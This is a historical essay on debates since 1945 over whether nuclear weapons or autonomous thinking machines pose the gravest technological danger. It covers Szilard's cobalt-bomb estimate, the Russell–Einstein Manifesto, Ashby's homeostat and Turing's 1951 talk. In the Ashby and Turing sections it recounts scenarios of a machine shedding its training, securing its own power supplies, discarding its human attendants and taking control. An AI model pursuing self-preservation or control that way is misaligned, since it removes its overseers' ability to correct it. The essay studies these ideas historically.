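# Weapons or autonomous machines: the debate since 1945 over the main danger of advanced technology

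## What was being compared when people set the bomb against the thinking machine?

Since 1945, scientists and philosophers have disagreed about the gravest danger of advanced technology. On the weapons-centred view, the gravest or most urgent danger comes from destructive devices, above all nuclear ones, and from the people and states that hold them. On the autonomy-centred view, it comes from machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee, understand in time or correct. A third group denies that any single invention is the source. The atomic bomb and the electronic computer both came out of the war, and people began to compare them almost at once.

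By 1960 the comparison had reached American television. On 26 October that year, the network CBS broadcast *The Thinking Machine*, an hour-long programme about computers and the brain made with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The presenter, the actor David Wayne, opened it by telling viewers that the digital computer "may be of even greater importance than the atomic bomb". MIT's page on the film ties it to the institute's centennial in 1961, but *Can Machines Really Think?* (1960), a press release from the sponsor, American Machine & Foundry Company, and a New York Times preview of 2 October 1960 confirm the earlier date.

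Wayne compared the bomb and the computer in "importance" and did not call the computer the more dangerous of the two. The scientists quoted in the press release were arguing instead about whether machines can think. The biologist Patrick Wall saw no sign yet of machines breaking the rules that people had built into them. Oliver Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, was sure that machines would think within his lifetime, and said their behaviour did not worry him. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robot of science fiction within ten or fifteen years.

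Earlier comparisons had ranked the computer against the bomb by importance, power, military value or speed of improvement, and someone could put the computer first on all four and still think the bomb more dangerous. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, recalled in *Cybernetics* (1948) that well before Nagasaki he had seen in automatic control another social power "of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". The harm he described there was economic. Machines would do to routine brainwork what the steam shovel had done to digging, and would leave the average person with nothing to sell. John Kobler, in The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), put the computer's power for good or evil above that of nuclear fission, but then conceded that computers "merely count and measure".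 In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Century of Science; The paperwork revolution*, a radio talk apparently from the mid-1950s, the speaker judged ten years of progress in computers a bigger step than the one from chemical to atomic explosives. Alexander Blade's *The Brain* (1948), a story in the pulp magazine Amazing Stories, featured a giant machine that the magazine billed as a greater weapon than the atom bomb.

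### The two technologies from 1945 to 1965

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, and released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years later. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and it releases far more energy than a fission bomb. The first full-scale American test, in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT), some 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An American test in March 1954 reached 15 megatons, and a Soviet test in October 1961 reached about 50.

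The area a bomb's blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure rises roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area rises with the square of that cube root. A bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima therefore flattens about a hundred times the area, not counting fire or fallout, which is enough to destroy a large city.

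Delivery changed as much as yield did. In 1945 a propeller aircraft took hours to carry a bomb to its target. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957. The United States had its first Atlas missiles on alert in 1959, and from 1962 it deployed the solid-fuelled Minuteman, which crews could fire within minutes of an order. A warhead took about half an hour to travel from one country to the other. Journalists and strategists spoke of push-button war, in which each side would launch its missiles within minutes of a single command.

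Computers of the same years were large, unreliable and narrow. Kobler described how the Mark II at Harvard calculated the most economical speeds for a new bomber. A mathematician spent two days putting 100 items of data onto punched tape, and the machine then produced 7,920 results in thirty-six hours. By hand, the job would have taken him a month, working around the clock. Two days without an error was about the record for such machines. When MIT showed its Whirlwind computer on television in 1951, the machine filled 3,100 square feet and, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 20th*, stored up to 2,048 words of 16 digits, or about four kilobytes. Its successors ran the US Air Force's computerised air defence. The TX-0, a transistorised computer that CBS filmed at MIT in 1960, had 4,096 words of memory, according to the museum's *What Happened on October 26th*.

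The number of computers grew faster than their abilities. Sungook Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) counts seven general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), which the journal received two days before the CBS broadcast, lists what they could do. A few programs proved mathematical theorems "of rather undistinguished character", a few played games and occasionally beat their designers, and some told hand-printed letters apart.

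Minsky also explained why the list was so short. In principle a computer can solve any well-defined problem by trying every possible answer, but a complete search of chess involves some 10<sup>120</sup> moves, and he reckoned that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long. A program needs shortcuts to pick out the promising attempts, and in 1960 researchers had good ones for only a handful of problems. He still believed that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and quite possibly dominate it. People who agreed on the facts could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the computer, depending on whether they judged it by what it did in 1960 or by where it seemed to be heading.

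The two technologies also depended on each other, so people who set the bomb against the computer were comparing a weapon with one of the tools its designers used. According to Kobler, the Harvard group learned only after Hiroshima that a puzzling wartime problem from the Army had been part of the mathematics of the atom bomb. In 1950 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was sending IBM a problem of nine million operations for its largest calculator, and IBM's mathematicians could not work out the problem's purpose. In April 1961 IBM delivered STRETCH to the same laboratory for research on nuclear and thermonuclear energy. Computers and Automation (1961) called STRETCH the most powerful computer yet built.

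### Feedback, learning and self-organisation

The fear of machines rested on a few engineering ideas, which a thermostat illustrates. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference, and then measures again. Engineers call this loop feedback, because the result of the machine's last action comes back as information for the next.

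Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, explained feedback with the example of a lift. If the outer door opens when the lift should have arrived, a passenger may step into an empty shaft. With feedback, the door opens only when the lift is actually there. He also described how feedback can fail. A gun slowed by frozen grease can measure its lag and apply extra force to compensate. If the force is too great, the gun swings past its target, corrects, overshoots the other way, and may swing wider each time.

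An ordinary thermostat applies the same rule on its thousandth day as on its first. If it recorded how long the house took to warm up and used that record to start the boiler earlier on cold mornings, it would be a learning machine, meaning one that uses the results of past actions to change the rules by which it chooses later ones. Wiener drew the same distinction in a passage reprinted in the weblog post *Wiener on control versus learning* (2010). He described a machine as regulating itself when feedback merely corrects its performance, and as learning when feedback can change "the general method and pattern of performance".

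The post calls this distinction strange because it treats numerical data as a simple special case. The complaint has some merit, since a program's rules can themselves be a list of numbers, and whether a new number counts as data or as a new rule then depends on how an engineer describes the program. But there is still a practical difference, because an owner who has read the manual of an ordinary thermostat knows what it will do next winter, while the owner of the learning version would also have to know what has happened to it in use.

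A self-organising machine changes its internal arrangement in response to its surroundings. A heating system of this kind might start with its sensors and radiators connected at random, then keep changing the connections until the temperature holds steady. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a device of this general kind, the homeostat, in the 1940s. Another was the Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It was modelled on a network of nerve cells and learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Hong notes that the US Navy paid for the Perceptron in the hope that a computer that could learn would help with the growing complexity of military operations. No one specifies the final arrangement of a self-organising machine in advance, so its builder may have to study it afterwards to find out how it works.

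### Three things that autonomy can mean

A machine's autonomy is the degree to which it acts, revises its rules or chooses its aims without human intervention. A machine can have one of these abilities without the others.

Many machines in 1960 operated without a person controlling them. Wiener's examples included guided missiles, the controls of chemical plants, and the photoelectric doors at Pennsylvania Station in New York. Far fewer machines changed their own rules. The best known was the checkers program of Arthur Samuel at IBM, which adjusted its own method of evaluating a position. No machine set its own aims, and even Samuel's program could not change its goal of winning.

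The Western in the CBS programme shows how easily an observer can mistake one ability for another. Douglas Ross and his colleagues at MIT wrote a program that made the TX-0 print stage directions for a gunfight between a robber and a sheriff. Wherever the action could branch, the program gave each branch *k* a score:

P<sub>k</sub> = a<sub>k0</sub> + a<sub>k1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>k2</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>k16</sub>b<sub>16</sub>

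The *b*s describe the scene at that moment, such as whether the sheriff can see the robber and how much the robber has drunk. The *a*s are weights that the programmers chose. The program turned the scores into probabilities and used a random number to pick a branch. For an unhurt sheriff with a clear view and bullets to spare, the scores for hitting, nicking and missing the robber were 10, 60 and 10, so he missed one shot in eight. After a bullet nicked the sheriff, the scores became 10, 70 and 40, and he missed one shot in three.

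The results looked inventive. In fifty trial runs the computer never printed the same script twice, and in one version the sheriff put his gun in the robber's holster, poured whiskey into a glass and drank from the bottle. Yet the operating notes that the programmer Harrison Morse wrote for Ross that month, in an internal MIT memorandum, explain how to reproduce any play exactly by keeping the same weights and starting from the same random number. The weights changed only when a person typed in new ones. Ross and Morse could not have guessed a given script in advance, but the program did not alter its rules and had no aim of its own. Surprising output alone is weak evidence that a machine is autonomous in any sense beyond acting without a person.

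A machine's danger also depends heavily on what it is connected to, so it does not rise steadily from one ability to the next. A guided missile that never learns is more dangerous than a checkers program that rewrites its own rules, because the missile can kill a great many people and the program can only play checkers. In the sponsor's press release, Shannon sketched a future general machine with sense organs, a computer that learns from experience, and something like a hand to affect the world. This design joins learning to action, but Shannon did not say who would choose the machine's aims.

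### What "the main danger" can mean

The phrase "main danger" covers at least five questions: how soon the harm could come, how likely it is, how many people it would kill, whether the survivors could recover, and what anyone can do about it. Two people who answer all five alike may still name different main dangers, because one ranks dangers by how soon they could arrive and the other by how many people they would kill.

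Even the most severe disasters can differ in whether humanity could recover from them. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, and forecasting studies often set the threshold at 10 per cent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a third of the world's people would be a global catastrophe worse than any in recorded history, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt over the following centuries.

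A danger can also be more immediate without being greater. Suppose a family of four lives in a house with faulty wiring, on a cliffside street that the sea is undermining. The wiring has a one in ten chance of starting a fire this winter that would kill all four. The cliff will hold for twenty years, and then has a one in ten chance of collapsing and killing the street's 200 residents. The expected deaths are 0.4 from the wiring and 20 from the cliff. The family should still call the electrician first, since the repair takes a day. But if a sea wall takes twenty years to build, the residents also have to start on it this winter.

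In 1960 the bomb was the more imminent danger. The weapons existed, the missiles were going on alert, and tests had shown what a single warhead could do. The probability of nuclear war was much harder to judge, because two nuclear-armed states had never fought a full-scale war and there was no record to estimate it from. Almost everything about the thinking machine was uncertain, including whether it would exist within Shannon's fifteen years. Governments could at least negotiate over warheads, whereas Wiener had written in 1948 that scientists could not suppress the new computing techniques, and that trying to would only hand them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

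Few writers of the period compared the two dangers on these questions. Most wrote mainly about one, so it is hard to tell how they ranked the two. A physicist who campaigned against the hydrogen bomb for ten years may have thought it the worst danger, but he may equally have focused on it because it was the most immediate, because a campaign could affect it, or because he had helped to build it.

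## Why did many writers put nuclear weapons first?

Few writers who stressed nuclear weapons ranked them against thinking machines. Their case, pieced together from articles, broadcasts and public statements, has five premises: nuclear weapons exist; tests or sound calculations show what they do; hostile states hold them; the leaders of those states would have only minutes to decide whether to fire; and the worst could happen without any further invention. Anyone who accepts all five has good reason to deal with nuclear weapons before any danger that depends on a future discovery.

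| Premise | Hydrogen bomb, February 1950 | Hydrogen bomb, about 1960 | Thinking machine, about 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device exists | No, only fission bombs | Yes | Computers did, but none with aims of its own |
| Its effects are known | Roughly, by calculation | Yes, from tests | No |
| Hostile states hold it | Both sides had fission bombs | Yes | Both sides had ordinary computers |
| The decision takes minutes | No, bombers took hours | Yes, with missiles | Computers worked faster than people, mostly on sums |
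| No further invention is needed | No | Yes | No |

Thinking machines most clearly failed the first and last premises, that the technology existed and that its effects were known. Nobody had built a machine that chose its own aims, and Minsky's account of why exhaustive search was hopeless showed how much researchers still had to invent. Nor could anyone describe such a machine closely enough to calculate what it would do.

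But the hydrogen bomb was once hypothetical too. In a radio discussion printed as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), the physicist Hans Bethe, who had directed theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that nobody had made the bomb or even settled how to make it. The chemist Harrison Brown raised a common objection, asking why people should worry about something that did not exist. Bethe answered that they had to discuss the bomb before the armed forces built their plans around it, as they had already done with the fission bomb. Someone worried about thinking machines could have given the same answer, though the physicists had a firmer basis for their forecast because they understood the nuclear reactions involved and expected a working bomb within several years.

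All five premises concern urgency. To show that nuclear weapons were also the gravest danger, a writer needed a further claim about how many people they could kill. Physicists had been working on that question since the war.

### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would heat the surrounding air and might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Teller later examined the problem with E. J. Konopinski and C. Marvin in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known as LA-602.

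For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons cause most of the loss by giving off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. The three physicists compared the gain with the loss at each temperature, and when they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made spreading more likely. They assumed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows and that all the energy released stays where it is produced.

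Even on these assumptions, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed as the air grew hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. But heating a large enough ball of air, about 57 metres in radius, to that temperature would take the complete fission of some 1,500 tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The physicists thought at most 1 per cent would. In the Hiroshima bomb, less than one kilogram of uranium underwent fission.

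"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called for further work on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It also warned that even a nuclear reaction in the air that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination.

Sources disagree on the report's date. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015), the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn calls it probably the first piece of existential risk research and dates it to six months before the first nuclear test, which would be January 1945. A notice from IFPAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, gives April 1946, and other citations give August 1946. The 1946 dates are more credible, and they put the written report after the test of July 1945. But physicists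 had done the main calculations before the test, so Tallinn is right that scientists checked for this danger in advance, though not in the report he cites.

The result ruled out one way for a single explosion to end the world. Anyone who still thought nuclear weapons could cause human extinction had to explain how a war would do it.

### Szilard's calculation

President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. NBC broadcast the discussion with Bethe and Brown on 26 February. The other two speakers were the physicists Frederick Seitz and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Szilard had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic energy.

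Bethe expected the blast from a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the existing ones to cause almost complete destruction ten miles away. Seitz added that the flash would severely burn people twenty miles away. Szilard thought the main expense would be defence, which meant moving people out of the cities. He expected the country to spend $15 billion a year on dispersing its coastal cities alone, on top of $25 billion for general defence. A full dispersal would move thirty to sixty million people.

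Dispersal would not help against radioactivity. Bethe pointed out that neutrons from hydrogen bombs would turn nitrogen in the air into carbon 14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. Szilard replied that it would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs to endanger life that way, but that a designer could make the bomb more dangerous by surrounding it with an element that captures the neutrons and becomes strongly radioactive. If the radioactive material lasted about five years, it would have time to drift around the world and settle as dust. He calculated that fifty tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would kill everyone.

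When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the discussion in April, Szilard added a note on his method. He took cobalt as an example and assumed the dust would spread evenly over the earth's surface. Fifty tons of neutrons would then leave about five trillion radioactive atoms on every square centimetre. A person exposed to them until they decayed would receive around 10,000 roentgens (the unit then used for X-ray doses). A dose of 1,000 roentgens kills if it comes all at once, but a body can stand more over several years, so Szilard allowed a wide margin. He conceded that much of the hydrogen might fail to burn, but thought that accumulating even 10,000 tons of it over ten years would not strain the American economy. The supply of cobalt was a harder limit. A cobalt atom weighs about 59 times as much as a neutron, so capturing fifty tons of neutrons takes nearly 3,000 tons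 of cobalt even with no waste.

To explain why a country might build such a weapon, Szilard imagined a long war that the United States was about to win. The Russians could threaten to set off their bombs and kill everybody unless the Americans stopped, and he thought the Americans would have to stop. Brown asked whether any nation would carry out the threat. Szilard did not know, but he doubted that anyone would risk ignoring it. The bombs would not have to reach enemy territory. Brown drew the "ironical conclusion" that it would be easier to kill everyone in the world than to kill only some of them, and Szilard agreed.

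### Lilienthal's objection and the answer to it

David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the four speakers in a speech at New York's Town Hall on 1 March. TIME quoted him as wanting no part of "the new Cult of Doom". He argued that frightening descriptions would not deter the rulers of Russia, because men who scare easily do not come to rule a large part of the earth. Such descriptions would only make Americans feel helpless, he said, which suited the Communists. He also complained that the speakers might have given the Russians ideas, and dismissed the talk of moving thirty million people as nonsense, saying everyone knew it was impossible. But in the same speech he criticized the arms race too, calling it a "mountainous error" to believe that ever bigger bombs would make the country safer.

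Szilard answered in the New York Herald Tribune three days later. He pointed out that Lilienthal had called the statements frightening, but not false. He agreed that there was no use in shouting that the theatre was on fire to people looking for a hidden exit, but if a house really was burning, he opposed keeping it secret from the people inside. Neither the President nor the Commission had told Americans what the decision to build the bomb would involve.

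That was a fair reply to Lilienthal if the danger was real, but other physicists doubted that it was. According to TIME, they objected that nobody knew how much prolonged radiation a person could survive, and that a cloud spread over a continent would become too thin to do much harm. Brown had suggested in an earlier broadcast that winds could carry the cloud across an enemy country, but they thought the winds were too irregular to do so reliably. They also argued that killing everyone in the world would take an improbably large amount of material. In Engineering and Science's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Robert Bacher, a physicist who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that some of the frightening statements were physically possible but described events too unlikely to take seriously for the time being.

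The scientist James Arnold made the most direct check of Szilard's claim. According to The Harvard Crimson (1950), he estimated that a hydrogen-cobalt bomb of this kind would cost about $40 billion and would still leave some areas lightly contaminated and some people alive. He questioned Szilard's assumption that the dust would settle in an even layer, on which the figure of fifty tons depended. But Szilard expected the country to spend at least $40 billion in a single year on defence and dispersal. Arnold's estimate therefore weakened the case for extinction but still implied that a rich state could cause a global catastrophe.

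The sceptics were also wrong about radioactive residue. Many physicists had told TIME that it would be extremely difficult to design a bomb whose residue did serious damage at a distance, but the American Bravo test, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954, did such damage even though nobody had designed it to spread radioactivity in the way Szilard described. A caption in Bethe's *1950* (2025), a reprint of his article from the year of the broadcast, gives Bravo's expected yield as six megatons, less than half of what it produced. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat more than eighty miles away and made the crew ill, and one of them died that September. Ash also fell on inhabited islands farther off.

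### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Einstein had warned two weeks before the 1950 broadcast that a successful hydrogen bomb would make the annihilation of all life technically possible. In April 1955, a few days before he died, he signed a statement drafted by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell presented it in London on 9 July, with the signatures of nine other scientists, including Max Born, Linus Pauling and Joseph Rotblat.

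The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 drew on the results of the Bravo test. It argued that the destruction of great cities would be one of the lesser disasters of a war with hydrogen bombs, because humanity might recover from it over a few centuries. It treated radioactive particles as the greater danger because they would spread much farther and kill most people slowly. The manifesto claimed only that such a war "might possibly put an end to the human race", and it acknowledged that no one could be sure how far the particles would travel.

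This argument is stronger than Szilard's in one respect, because it requires only a large war fought with weapons both sides were already acquiring, not a government that sets out to build a doomsday device. How many bombs it would take was still uncertain, and the signatories gave no figure. They also did not consider the smoke from burning cities, which later researchers identified as another possible cause of global catastrophe.

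The signatories proposed abolishing war itself. They supported an agreement to renounce hydrogen bombs, but expected both sides to start making them again as soon as a war broke out. They saw the danger as partly in the weapon and partly in the states that would use it, whereas John von Neumann, in an essay of the same year, and Günther Anders, soon afterwards, looked beyond any single invention. The manifesto is evidence that eleven eminent people thought nuclear war might end humanity. It doesn't mention computers, so it is not evidence that they had considered thinking machines and judged them less dangerous.

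### Two writers who did rank the dangers

Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, wrote in *Inventing the Future* (1963) that civilisation faced three great dangers. He numbered nuclear war first, overpopulation second and what he called the Age of Leisure third. In the Age of Leisure, automation would let a small minority do all the necessary work and leave everyone else without a purpose. Gabor thought people were psychologically less prepared for leisure than for war or hunger, so his order does not show which danger he found hardest to cope with. It is also little evidence about the autonomy-centred view, because the machines he had in mind would cause trouble by being so good at what their owners wanted them to do.

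John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Michigan, ranked many problems in *What We Must Do*, an article in the journal Science in November 1969. He sorted them by how soon each crisis would come and by its intensity, which he defined as the number of people affected multiplied by how badly it would affect them. He gave the highest grade of intensity, total annihilation, to escalation to nuclear war or to war with radiological, chemical or biological weapons. He expected that danger to be acute within five years and to remain so for up to twenty, after which people would either have solved the problem or be dead.

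Platt judged nuclear war a graver danger than unemployment from automation, which he placed several grades lower in his table, among the exaggerated dangers and hopes. He did not include machines that escape their makers' control.

He also repeated an estimate that the "half-life" of humanity under repeated nuclear confrontations might be only ten to twenty years, meaning that the chance of destruction would reach one half in that time. If the risk is constant, that is between 3 and 7 per cent a year. Almost fifty-seven years have now passed since the article without a nuclear war. The chance of that was about 14 per cent if the half-life was twenty years, and about 2 per cent if it was ten. The estimate probably overstated the risk, though we cannot tell by how much from a single run of years.

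### Did Edmund Berkeley change his mind?

Edmund Berkeley is a useful test because he wrote about both dangers for more than twenty years. He was an insurance actuary who had worked on Harvard's computers as a naval officer during the war, and he helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer specialists. Berkeley (1949) devoted a chapter of *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* to how society might control thinking machines.

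Berkeley was concerned with what he called robot machines, which combine a machine that thinks with one that acts. He thought the danger would become great once antisocial people got hold of the controls, and doubted that the machines would become dangerous "of their own 'free will'". He named two chief harms, physical danger and unemployment, and discussed weapons under the first. He wrote that some existing weapons could kill most of the people on earth in a day or two if they fell into the wrong hands. This was an exaggeration in 1949, when the Soviet Union was about to test its first bomb and the American stockpile held a few hundred at most. He added that scientists had used mechanical brains to solve problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles.

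Berkeley proposed treating the two technologies together. He thought that if people were reasonable, an international agency would control guided missiles and robot pilots. It would also inspect the problems that people were solving on giant brains, since those problems might concern weapons of mass destruction. But he thought people were mostly unreasonable, and he saw prejudice as one of the largest obstacles. With atomic bombs, germ warfare and guided missiles at hand, he considered curing prejudice a chief requirement for human survival.

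*On the Procrustean Bed* (Longo, 2013) describes editorials that Edmund Berkeley published in 1958 in his magazine, *Computers and Automation*. In one, a stranger pays a locksmith to open a safe blindfolded. The locksmith succeeds after several years, then reads in a newspaper that the safe held an intelligent mechanism for directing flying weapons, with which the stranger can exterminate any person or city he chooses. Berkeley compared the locksmith to the computer scientists needed to design guidance for missiles with hydrogen warheads. He called on readers to discuss the issue, and about half of those who responded did not agree that such matters were their concern.

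In the same year he persuaded the ACM to set up a committee on the social responsibilities of computer people. Its chairman, Saul Gorn, thought at first that the association had a purely scientific function. Another member, Arvid Jacobson, wanted to keep questions of loyalty to country out of any resolution. The committee nevertheless concluded in its November 1958 report that computer specialists could not rightly ignore their responsibilities or hand them to someone else. As an example of an undesirable use, the members quoted William Pickering, head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, who expected radar and a computer to decide to destroy an enemy nation before any human could check the calculation. The danger came from the computer's speed, but it was catastrophic because the computer controlled a missile.

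Berkeley went further at the ACM's twenty-fifth anniversary dinner in August 1972, telling computer specialists working on military projects to leave their jobs and condemning Honeywell by name for designing antipersonnel bombs. Grace Hopper, who had worked with him at Harvard, led a walkout. Berkeley also predicted that humanity would be extinct within 500 years. According to Longo, he cited nuclear weapons and irreversible changes to the environment, including the build-up of carbon dioxide.

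His emphasis clearly changed between 1949, when he wrote about both unemployment and physical danger, and 1972, when he wrote mainly about war and extinction. There is much less evidence that he changed his ranking of weapons against thinking machines, because he gave no explicit ranking in the 1949 chapter and Longo reports none from later. In 1949 he feared that antisocial people would control a robot machine, and the stranger in his 1958 parable is such a person. The mechanism in the safe is supremely intelligent, but it does exactly what the stranger tells it to.

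## Why did some fear the machines themselves?

Unlike the mechanism in Berkeley's safe, which would have obeyed whoever owned it, the machines that a few scientists described in the same years might end up obeying nobody. W. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist who built the homeostat, described this possibility in detail in 1948. The mathematician Alan Turing described it more briefly in 1951, and I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, wrote about it from 1959 onwards. Norbert Wiener considered it in 1950 but decided that the people who used such machines were the more immediate threat.

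### How the homeostat worked

Ashby's *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) addresses a common objection that a machine cannot both follow fixed physical laws and reorganise itself. He thought there was good evidence that the nervous system does both, and he wanted to build a machine that would show how. Hallvard Haug's British Library article on Ashby's papers (2016) traces the machine to a notebook entry of 19 November 1946. Ashby built it from military surplus parts and demonstrated it in Bristol on 1 May 1948.

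The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, surrounded by coils. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage it picked up depended on the magnet's position. That voltage controlled the current the unit sent to the other three. The currents each unit received moved its magnet, which changed the current it sent out.

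Some patterns of connection in the homeostat brought the magnets back to the centre whenever a person pushed them aside, and others drove them outwards. The first kind produced negative feedback, which reduces a deviation, as in a thermostat, and the second produced positive feedback, which increases it. Ashby's example was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, which steers its shells towards the aircraft if the feedback is negative and away from it if someone wires the feedback the wrong way round.

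The designer of a gun works out the wiring beforehand, but Ashby left the homeostat to find its own. Each unit had a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position set up different connections, with strengths that Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet swung so far that its unit's current passed a fixed limit, the switch stepped to the next position. Four switches gave 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, possible settings. The machine stepped from one to another until it reached a stable one, where every current stayed within its limit and the switches stopped.

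Ashby's colleagues tried to disrupt the machine. They reversed a connection, turned a magnet round, put bars across the troughs so that the magnets could swing only one way, and tied two magnets together with a glass fibre. Each time, the switches began stepping again and it settled into a new stable setting.

Ashby told TIME that the homeostat's behaviour was thinking, and the magazine remarked that a seesaw or a sunflower also responds to changes in its situation. That is a fair objection to the word "thinking", but the homeostat, unlike a seesaw, altered its own connections. Ashby admitted a more serious limitation, which was that the machine lost its old adaptation whenever it found a new one, like a child who could learn two times three only by forgetting two times two. It organised itself but barely learned, since it kept no record of the settings that had failed.

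### What Ashby's machine would come to serve

Ashby described the homeostat in "Design for a Brain", which appeared in the British journal Electronic Engineering in 1948, according to ashby.info, a website on his work. The Australian magazine Radio Science reprinted it in 1949 as "Design for an Electronic Brain". The article ends with a warning based on a comparison of two ways to build a chess machine.

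Ashby described two game-playing machines. The first, which he called a "slave-brain", was an ordinary computer that judged positions by its designer's criteria. He thought it would play no better than its designer, and no better in its thousandth game than in its first. He was wrong about that limit, because a computer that applies its designer's criteria to millions of positions can calculate further ahead than the designer can. Ashby expected no trouble from this machine, since its designer could say what every part was for. The second was a perfected homeostat, whose only feedback would be a signal when it made an illegal move or lost. It would start with more or less random moves and keep the lines of play that led to wins, and eventually it could beat the man who built it.

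Ashby then imagined giving a machine of the second kind the world's political and economic problems to solve. It would take in tables of statistics and put out instructions that gradually worked, though they made little sense to the people who carried them out. He saw two disadvantages. The designer would have to fix many details, such as the voltages of the tubes, without knowing how they would affect the machine's behaviour, and so would give it a "temperament" whether he meant to or not. One machine might try immediate violent action on every problem, while another went on collecting information for ever. The machine would also be too complex for its designer to understand.

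The other disadvantage, perhaps the more serious, was what Ashby called selfishness. The machine would judge an action by how the feedback affected the machine, not by how the action benefited people. Its makers would train it to benefit them, but if it really developed powers of its own, it was "bound eventually to recover from this". Its plans would begin to favour supplies of power and cheap tubes. People who depended on the plans would agree to bury the machine for safety, lock its power switches on, and spend more and more of the national budget on it. They might hardly notice when the tube factories began delivering straight to the machine, or when it drew power from its own atomic piles (nuclear reactors). They might not realise that it had already decided to do without its human attendants.

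Ashby told a story about a machine and suggested that the simplest way to find out how it would end was to "make the thing and see". It is hard to tell from this how worried he was. Nuclear energy appears in the story only as the machine's power supply, and he did not say whether the machine or the bomb was more dangerous.

The homeostat partly supports the claim that training would wear off. It discarded any setting that stopped working when its surroundings changed, but its test for a good setting was always whether the magnets stayed near the centre. If people used only rewards to teach such a machine to serve them, the training would last only as long as the rewards continued. It would be better to make good service part of the test.

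Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, described a machine of this sort. He first raised the objection that a machine can select only what its designer has made it select, then answered that selection can happen in two stages, as when a gardener chooses a sieve and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. The second selection can be much larger than the first. A man who decides which of two plumbers to ring selects one bit, the amount of information in a yes or no. His secretary, who finds the number among 50,000 in the directory, selects log<sub>2</sub> 50,000, or 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer could specify a few conditions for society and leave the machine to find an organisation that met them. Ashby's example conditions were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would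 come to rest only when the real economy met all three.

This planner is not selfish in the 1948 sense, because its test concerns other people's lives. But it would need power and tubes to keep working, so it would have some reason to protect its supplies. It would also come to rest if the government conscripted the unemployed, unless the designer had thought to forbid that.

### Was Turing joking?

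In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) asked listeners to suppose that machines could learn to think. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

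Butler had been making the point since 1863. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines, starts with his essay "Darwin among the Machines", which described people as creating their own successors and called for the destruction of every machine. Turing gave a reason that did not apply to Butler's steam engines. A human expert's knowledge largely dies with him, and each student has to start from the beginning, while machines that lasted and shared what they learned would lose much less. But Turing's argument skips a step, because greater intelligence does not by itself bring power. Chess champions, for example, do not run governments. Turing did not describe how the machines would gain power, as Ashby had tried to do with his locked switches and his budget.

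The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was partly making fun of the idea. In *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press), she recalls that newspapers of the time warned that the "controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and found a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". She argues that he mocked both this alarm and the utopian hopes that went with it. As evidence, she cites his use of *Erewhon* and his comment that we face a "similar danger and humiliation" from the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us.

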